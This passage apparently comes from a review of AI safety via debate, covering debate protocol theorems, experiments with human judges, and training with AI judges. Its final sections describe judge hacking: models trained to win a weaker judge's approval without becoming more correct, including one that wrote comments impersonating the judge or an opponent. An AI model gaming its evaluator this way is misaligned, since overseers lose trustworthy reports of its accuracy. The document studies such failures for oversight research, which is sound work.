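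Most of the work falls to the debaters, who must be able to produce a complete argument that people could verify given enough time, and to predict people's judgments very accurately along the way. The protocol does not help with an answer whose full justification is too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### Letting Bob be unsure

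*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to opening only one branch of a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

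Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim the same way, he will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice earns a reward only when she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the reward is proportional to his error. Obfuscation therefore gains her almost nothing, and Bob wins if neither debater can locate the flaw.

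An honest Alice faces a different risk, that Bob will give low probabilities to true claims. The available reward therefore grows each round. Bob must eventually either contradict his earlier estimates or disagree with the human judge at the end, and Alice then earns more than the total of her earlier losses.

The main theorem is that against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her score close to zero by choosing probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. He needs effort comparable to hers, but the bound on that effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small fixed number.

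Bob's new power can also defeat correct arguments, since he can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. An argument from the majority of a large medical literature may be stable enough, with a ρ of 4. A mathematical proof in which every line must hold has a high ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for fuzzier ones.

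The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. This is safe, but the protocol may not be very useful if most true claims are like that. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist wherever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. How often this happens in practice is unknown, and a judge may not be able to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

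Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Barnes later added that she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. This seems right, because in 2020 she asked how to tell fragile honest arguments from obfuscated dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. It does stop obfuscation from being a winning strategy, which matters a great deal in training.

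The guarantee has two more limits. It holds on average over many questions, so a wrong answer to any particular question may still go unpunished. It also requires Bob to be about as capable as Alice and to have access to what she knows. Irving expects that a much stronger Alice could steer the debate to points where Bob can't defend himself.

An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

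### Making fragile arguments lose

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, also published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can object that an argument is too fragile to be worth checking. If the argument isn't too fragile, he checks a random part of it.

The running example is a claim that is true if the majority of published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a lie, just over a quarter.

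Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A lie about one paper is enough to reverse the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would find the lie only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. Under the new protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument depends too much on single papers, so he doesn't need to find the lie.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, generalizes this to any kind of argument. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight. When Alice relies on 66 papers, it takes 17 reversals to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she relies on 50, reversing any one of them overturns the result, so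 each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her lies would overturn it, so the weights of her lies add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ. Bob's chance of picking a lie is therefore at least 1/ρ.

A full debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question and splits it into subclaims, with an answer to each. Her answers must add up to her conclusion.
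2. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, such as 4, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random by weight, and Alice has to argue for her answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* levels, a human judge decides the one subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

If Alice starts with a wrong answer, a single run catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. At a depth of 3 with a limit of 4, that is 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Sixty-four runs would catch her about 63% of the time, and 191 runs 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 others, the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints.

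This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, so Alice can't make up for lying on a few questions by doing well on the rest. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, and Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable without that dependence.

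However, it excludes the same fragile arguments, some of which are important. The claim that the contract with the expensive comma has no mistakes is true only if every clause is right, so with 99 clauses ρ is 99 and random checking saves nothing. Drug safety is similar. A debater can show that ibuprofen is unsafe for a patient by pointing to one interaction, so ρ is 1. To show that it is safe, the debater has to rule out every interaction, because any one would overturn that conclusion. A protocol with a limit of 4 would reject this argument even if the drug were safe.

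Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any of them is wrong. That is fair advice about evidence, but developers would particularly like to save expert time on contracts and prescriptions, where the task itself makes the answer depend on every judgment being right.

### Which costs fall on whom

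A method that needs few human judgments can still require a great deal of work from the debaters. The table compares four ways to settle the 99-way argument at depth three. It assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, and that 95% confidence is enough for random checking.

| Method | Debaters' work | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| People check every endpoint | Alice writes out the whole argument | 970,299 |
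| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice writes out the whole argument and Bob checks it | 1 |
| Sensitivity protocol, with a person judging every run | Up to about 57,000 answers from Alice | 191 |
| Sensitivity protocol, with Bob searching first | The same answers, plus Bob's predictions of the judge | 1 |

Alice gives 99 answers at each of three levels, or 297 per run and about 57,000 over 191 runs. That is about one-seventeenth of the number of endpoints. If a person settles every run, the protocol uses more human judgment than doubly-efficient debate, though it reduces the debaters' work.

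Bob can bring the number of human judgments back down if he predicts the judge well. He can make the random checks himself against a copy of Alice, and call in a person only when he finds an answer he expects that person to reject. The fewer prediction errors he makes, the closer the number of human judgments gets to one. Early in training, Bob may have little to base his predictions on, so people would probably have to settle more of the runs.

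Even 191 judgments would be affordable. At 15 minutes each, as in the earlier estimate, they would take about 48 hours and cost roughly $5,250 at Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour. Checking all 970,299 endpoints would take more than 242,000 hours and cost almost $27 million. Depth is the bigger problem, because at depth ten the same limit of 4 gives 4¹⁰, or just over a million, and either the debaters or the people judging them have to do that work.

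### Why better rules will not be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. They consider the easiest case for the overseers, in which Bob is honest, he and the judge work as a team, and they can see the whole argument at once. The team can learn about human judgment only by querying the oracle. The proof also assumes that each endpoint has a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many endpoints.

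Suppose an argument has depth *d*, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the team asks *m* questions. Some set of endpoints would overturn the conclusion if their answers were reversed, but the team has at most an *m*/ρ*ᵈ* chance of asking about any of them. If it doesn't, it sees the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the team needs at least 0.9 × ρ*ᵈ* questions, which is 58 when ρ is 4 and the depth is three. The protocol's 191 runs are about 3.3 times this minimum, and that ratio doesn't grow as arguments get deeper if the required confidence stays the same.

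The 58 questions include any that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so the lower bound does not rule out needing only one judgment from an actual person. It sets a minimum for how often the team must consult human judgment, real or predicted, and the total remains large for a contract with thousands of interdependent clauses.

Li and colleagues therefore conclude that further progress requires treating human judgment as more than a black box. The lower bound applies to each argument individually, so better rules can't help a claim whose best argument is fragile. A protocol would need some assumption that connects the answers to different questions, so that one answer gives information about questions nobody has asked. Classical interactive proofs get their power from using the code of the computation, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the code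 of human judgment. They hope a weaker assumption will be enough. They also wonder whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how much extra structure can reduce the number of human judgments needed. They distrust debate's assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them has reason to be truthful, so they use a single AI instead. One of their methods applies when changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. If the result would stay the same with 5% of the answers changed, the judge needs to answer on the order of 20 questions, however many the full task involves. This is a special case of low sensitivity, so it doesn't get around the lower bound. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust in this sense by asking several people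 and taking the majority answer, which works only if those people don't all make the same mistake.

Their other method goes beyond a black box by assuming that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function whose values in some places strongly constrain its values everywhere else. The judge then needs only one question, provided the AI lacks the computing power to break the cryptography involved. Chen and colleagues show how to convert any database into this form. Human judgment can't be converted this way, because someone would first have to write down all the answers.

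## How close do non-experts come to expert accuracy when AI helps them judge?

The theorems about debate assume that a person can correctly decide whichever step the debaters dispute. Experiments with human judges instead measure how often people answer a whole question correctly after getting help from an AI system, or from a person standing in for one. Interpreting these scores also requires knowing the expert ceiling, which is the accuracy that experts, or judges with full information, reach on the same task. Raising non-experts from 60% to 75% closes most of the gap if experts score 77%, but less than half of it if they score 95%.

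The experiments of 2022 to 2024 are dated because they used models far weaker than current ones. But they still provide most of the evidence that debate can bring non-experts close to expert accuracy, and later studies follow their designs.

### Talking to an unreliable model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a much simpler method than debate, in which people chatted with an assistant model that was often wrong. One task was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which has reading comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, while the model had the full text. Four people worked on each task, excluding the two strongest participants. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

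| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert ceiling | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The ceiling for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. The MMLU ceiling is only the benchmark creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do.

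The participants developed some sensible habits. They asked the model for facts and definitions before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. But they still accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. The participants learned the right answer after every question, which wouldn't happen if they were supervising a model on questions nobody could answer.

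In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. This suggests that some of them answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

The participants could have reached their MMLU score of 75.4% without ever catching the model in a mistake, by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. MMLU questions have four options, so people who score 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the others must know about 43% of them (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57). If they copied the model on the remaining 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 76% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76). This calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that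 the model does no worse on the questions people find hard. It doesn't prove that the participants worked this way.

Oversight is meant to catch mistakes. If AI help makes non-experts more accurate by combining what they know with what the model knows, the gain will shrink as models learn what only people used to know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on questions chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge. In the first, 192 participants discussed questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, participants searched the web to check the model's answers. They became more confident in those answers, including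 the wrong ones.

### When arguments added nothing

The first tests of debate-style arguments on long stories found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 professional writers to argue for assigned answers, some right and some wrong, and to support each argument with short extracts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a bigger one if that answer was wrong.

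The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help, and judges who had both scored 71.7%. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of respondents said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

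These writers never replied to each other, as they would in a debate, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and extracts answered 74.8% correctly, while those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

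In both experiments the judges could search the story themselves, and the extracts showed them the relevant passages. The arguments therefore added little beyond interpretation, and each judge got a persuasive interpretation in favor of each answer. Parrish and colleagues left open whether debate would help more on highly technical questions.

### Hiding the whole story

In 2023 Julian Michael's team at New York University used the same kind of questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* but never let the judges read the story. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so judges could trust that the words came from the story. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each option a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

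Nineteen people took turns debating and judging. Judges were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% of the time after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. Half of the judges scored at least 90% on the debates they judged.

The researchers put the accuracy ceiling at about 92.5%. They set it below 100% because the debaters, who had read the stories, rated the official answer as ambiguous in 10% of debates and wrong in another 3%, even though every unhurried reader in an earlier study had answered the selected questions correctly. Judges of human debates were about 8.5 points below the ceiling.

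The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the overall accuracy. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and by then the participants had more experience and the mix of people had changed. The difference between the two methods has a p-value of 0.04, which is fairly weak evidence when all the sessions came from the same 19 people.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotes it had already used. Dishonest AI consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants, so an opponent to expose their lies added little.

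A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got AI debaters to work in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. As before, judges couldn't see the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine.

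Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues set the ceiling for expert accuracy at 89%, the score of people who had read the stories for an earlier study. They regard this as a lower bound on expert accuracy because they kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. AI judges scored lower after debate, at 76%, but reached 92.5% when they could read the story.

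The judges had more practice than most lay people. Khan and colleagues recruited 30, kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, and gave them several weeks of practice. Letting the judges question the debaters didn't improve their accuracy, but the judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Discarding verdicts held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could use judges' confidence to send only the uncertain cases to an expert.

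Judges' mistakes in both studies often came from the honest side arguing badly. In Michael's experiment, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. More capable debaters would presumably miss less evidence, but they would also lie better, and neither study could show which improvement would affect human judges' accuracy more. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

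### Judges who already have an opinion

People often hold strong views on medical questions, and those views may be wrong, whereas few people hold strong views on the plot of an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Specialists had already checked the claims against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic, and the other half were sceptical of those views. The experiment didn't hide any information from the judges, but they hadn't read the research.

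The judges gave a first answer, followed three rounds of argument between copies of GPT-4o that had relevant sources to cite, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

Rahman and colleagues highlight that judges with mainstream views had final scores 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate raised these judges' scores by only 6.9 points, from 64.2% to 71.1%, and the rest of the gap comes mostly from consultancy making them worse. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a mainstream judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptical judges improved by 7 points with debate and by 5 with consultancy.

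The study didn't measure how specialists would have done as judges, so the judges' accuracy can only be compared with the answer key. They still got three in ten claims wrong after reading the best arguments GPT-4o could offer on each side.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments by number of judges, with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror life and exascale computing. For each topic, the researchers first asked which of two general statements was true, then balanced the sample so that roughly half of the judges started with the wrong general belief.

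For example, some judges believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded some exploratory research and lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated this in three short turns each. One pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

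Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who used a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate result is less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would score 50% because each question had two options. Judges started below that because many held a false general belief and the researchers had written the false statements to fit it. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate persuaded many judges to drop a mistake but left them far from reliable. Accuracy among those who began with the false belief rose from 20.0%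 to 44.4%, so most of them still gave the wrong answer.

The best human result came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three judges who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, which raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant. However, the groups never met, and the researchers assembled them afterwards from participants in the other experiments, so the voting results aren't independent confirmation that debate works.

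Discussing the debate after reading it did not measurably improve accuracy. When people discussed it in groups, accuracy was 63.0% after reading and 62.2% after the discussion, though confidence kept rising. When each person instead discussed it with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. They asked 89 people one question, showed them a debate on it, and then asked a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the final score was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). The researchers point out that this score is almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition. However, the difference between the two could be anywhere from 15 points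 in one direction to 13 in the other, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, and the results were more mixed than their title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. None of the three small open models improved, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

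The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. To create judges who could be wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made no significant overall difference to the others. It's hard to draw conclusions about persuasion from these results, because the models were told both to maintain their belief and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, and they may simply have followed one instruction more than the other.

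Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from having three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help a panel of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on this panel also had different assigned personalities, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

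The human judges improved more than most of the AI judges, but they had much more room to improve. GPT-5.2, one of the "weaker" judges, was 84.9% accurate when asked the questions directly, compared with 57.6% for people who had read a debate.

### A missing text and missing training

In the debate experiments with the highest scores, judges lacked only access to the story, and a single genuine quote may give them enough of it to decide. In Michael's human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, and debate was an efficient way to find the few lines that mattered.

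A judge without years of training needs more than the relevant facts. Suppose a patient with a swollen knee has a chart that lists warfarin. A doctor who hasn't seen the chart needs only that one verified line to know not to prescribe ibuprofen. A lay person can read the same line and not see why it matters, so a debater has to explain the danger of combining the two drugs. If the other debater replies that a stomach-protecting tablet would reduce the danger, the judge needs still more medical knowledge to assess that reply. A quote can prove that the drug's leaflet contains a warning, but the judge still has to decide how much the warning matters for this patient.

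At that point the judge depends on the explanations, and can be swayed by how they are presented as well as by whether they are true. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical techniques such as jargon and padding moved judges' verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

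Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, and that future models may instead have an advantage in reasoning or some other skill. They also expect their results to depend on the verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would have no way to tell.

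That second limit may help explain the lower scores in Carro's study. Carro and colleagues chose their questions to require specialist knowledge, but anyone could answer most of them by looking up a fact for a few minutes, which participants were told not to do. These judges still mostly lacked information, but their debaters stated facts on their own authority. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has no obvious way to tell a true account of it from an invented one. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to change an existing belief. Both explanations fit the results, and the study can't separate them.

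So even the experiments on specialist subjects reveal little about what years of training provide. Besides knowing many facts, a doctor can weigh conflicting signs, recognise an unusual case and notice when a reasonable-sounding argument has left something out. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because of their content and don't require long chains of reasoning. MMLU includes professional exam questions, some of which do need reasoning, but Bowman's participants answered them by chatting with a model. No comparable experiment has had both lay judges and specialists judge debates on such questions.

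Claims that debate can replace experts should therefore specify which kind of expert. In the QuALITY experiments, debate replaced about half an hour of reading. Saving reading time could also be valuable to trained experts. A cardiologist, for example, could judge a debate about a 300-page patient record without reading it all, provided the debaters had to quote it accurately. She would still need her training, but she could cover more patients. The experiments give much less reason to think that a lay person could replace her.

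### How much of the gap has closed

The experiments become easier to compare if each gain is expressed as a share of the distance to the ceiling:

share closed = (score with help − score without help) ÷ (ceiling − score without help)

With AI help, Bowman's MMLU participants closed (75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90 − 57.2), or 55%, of the gap between their unaided accuracy and expert accuracy. For judges who had no information and chose between two options, the calculation uses 50% as the unaided score.

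| Experiment | What judges lacked | Score without and with help | Ceiling | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU, chat | Specialist knowledge | 57.2%, 75.4% | 90% (a guess) | 55% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY, chat | Time to read | 48.6%, 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |
| Parrish and colleagues, arguments and replies | Time to read | 74.8%, 72.2% | Not measured | None |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debate | The story | 50%, 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
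| Khan and colleagues, AI debate | The story | 60%, 88% | 89% to 100% | 70% to 97% |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debate | Knowledge of the research | 63.2%, 70.1% | 100% (answer key) | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate, one judge | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3%, 57.6% | 100% (answer key) | 28% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate, weighted vote | Knowledge of the subject | 45.8%, 65.3% | 100% (answer key) | 36% |

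The last two figures are inflated because those judges started below chance. Measured from 50%, a single judge closed 15% of the gap and a weighted vote closed 31%. Using an answer key as the ceiling lowers the figures, since real specialists would make mistakes too. If specialists scored 90% on the COVID-19 claims, Rahman's judges would have closed 26% of the gap instead of 19%. Another weakness of the answer key in Carro's study is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialists checked them.

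Debate has closed at least 70% of the gap in both experiments where the judge lacked only a text and the debaters had to quote it accurately. It has closed between a seventh and a third of the gap when the judge lacks knowledge of a subject. Chatting with a model, without debate, closed 55% of the gap on MMLU, but people could have achieved this by combining their own knowledge with the model's.

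The type of gap may not account for the whole difference. Khan's judges had weeks of practice, while Carro's saw a single debate of at most 600 words. Better training for judges, longer debates or verified sources might raise scores on specialist questions considerably. An experiment in which lay people and specialists judged the same technical debates with the same documents would show how much of the remaining gap is due to specialist training. None of these studies had specialists judge alongside the non-experts, so we can only guess at the size of the gap on the tasks where expert judgment is scarcest.

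## Can a weaker AI model replace the human judge?

People can judge enough debates for an experiment, but training a model through debate may take millions of verdicts, so developers would like another AI model to judge instead.

Replacing human judges with a weaker AI model could save a lot of money. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had an open model judge around 50,000 debate transcripts for each question, at a cost of about $3. Paying people to spend 15 minutes on each transcript would cost nearly $1.4 million at Mercor's average rate. The AI judge cost so little partly because it gave its verdicts without reasoning first, but even if reasoning made it a hundred times as expensive, it would cost only $300.

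Human judges are also too slow for training on long tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at such a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that the reward comes from an AI model's verdicts.

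### Why a judge's errors matter more in training

An AI judge that is wrong about one answer in twenty would score 95% on an ordinary test, but it may do much worse in training. The model being trained earns a reward for any answer the judge accepts, and it learns to produce more answers like those. If the judge reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model may end up giving that kind most of the time, which is called judge hacking. An AI judge makes this easier because the model can try millions of answers on a judge that never learns from its mistakes.

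*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an extreme case, in a setup that suppressed the model's reasoning. Before training, a judge with no answer key passed 71.6% of the model's answers to grade-school maths problems. Training the model to win the judge's approval raised this to 93.8%, but the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge became no more lenient.

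The wrong answers that a judge accepts can look quite ordinary. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each child's number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

### Debates without training

The first large test of debate with AI judges, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), involved no training. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine sets of questions, with three weaker models and a copy of itself as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across all the tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

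A judge that answers the question alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

Debate had mixed results on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths and logic problems. It helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain because it was as capable as the debaters. These models are now very old, but Carro and colleagues have since also found that debate helps only some AI judges.

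The 2024 experiments also tested models arguing for the answer they would have chosen, which is closer to real training. A judge that heard only from such a model was about as easy to convince when the model was wrong as when it was right. Rewarding the model based on those verdicts would reinforce its existing mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at recognising a right one.

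*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters significantly improved judges' accuracy, which earlier attempts had not done. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate would teach a model to give better answers of its own.

### Training against a critic

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title as Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen, meaning that training never changed it. A round went like this:

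1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes that go her way. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*. If Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
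5. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned a high reward in each role.

When the judge solved the problems itself, it got about 67% right. Alice started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge assessed Alice's solutions without Bob. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge. On problems held back from training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed just under half of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a share known as the performance gap recovered:

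(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

This percentage is rather uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained with the answer key only once. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of its estimated range, debate would have closed about 65% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is better supported because it comes from four debate runs and three runs without Bob.

The more important difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady for much longer. This would help a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

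Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. She did this about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that models learn such tricks easily because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on many others, whereas a mathematical skill may help with only a few. When they trained models on a fifth of the problems, hacking began sooner.

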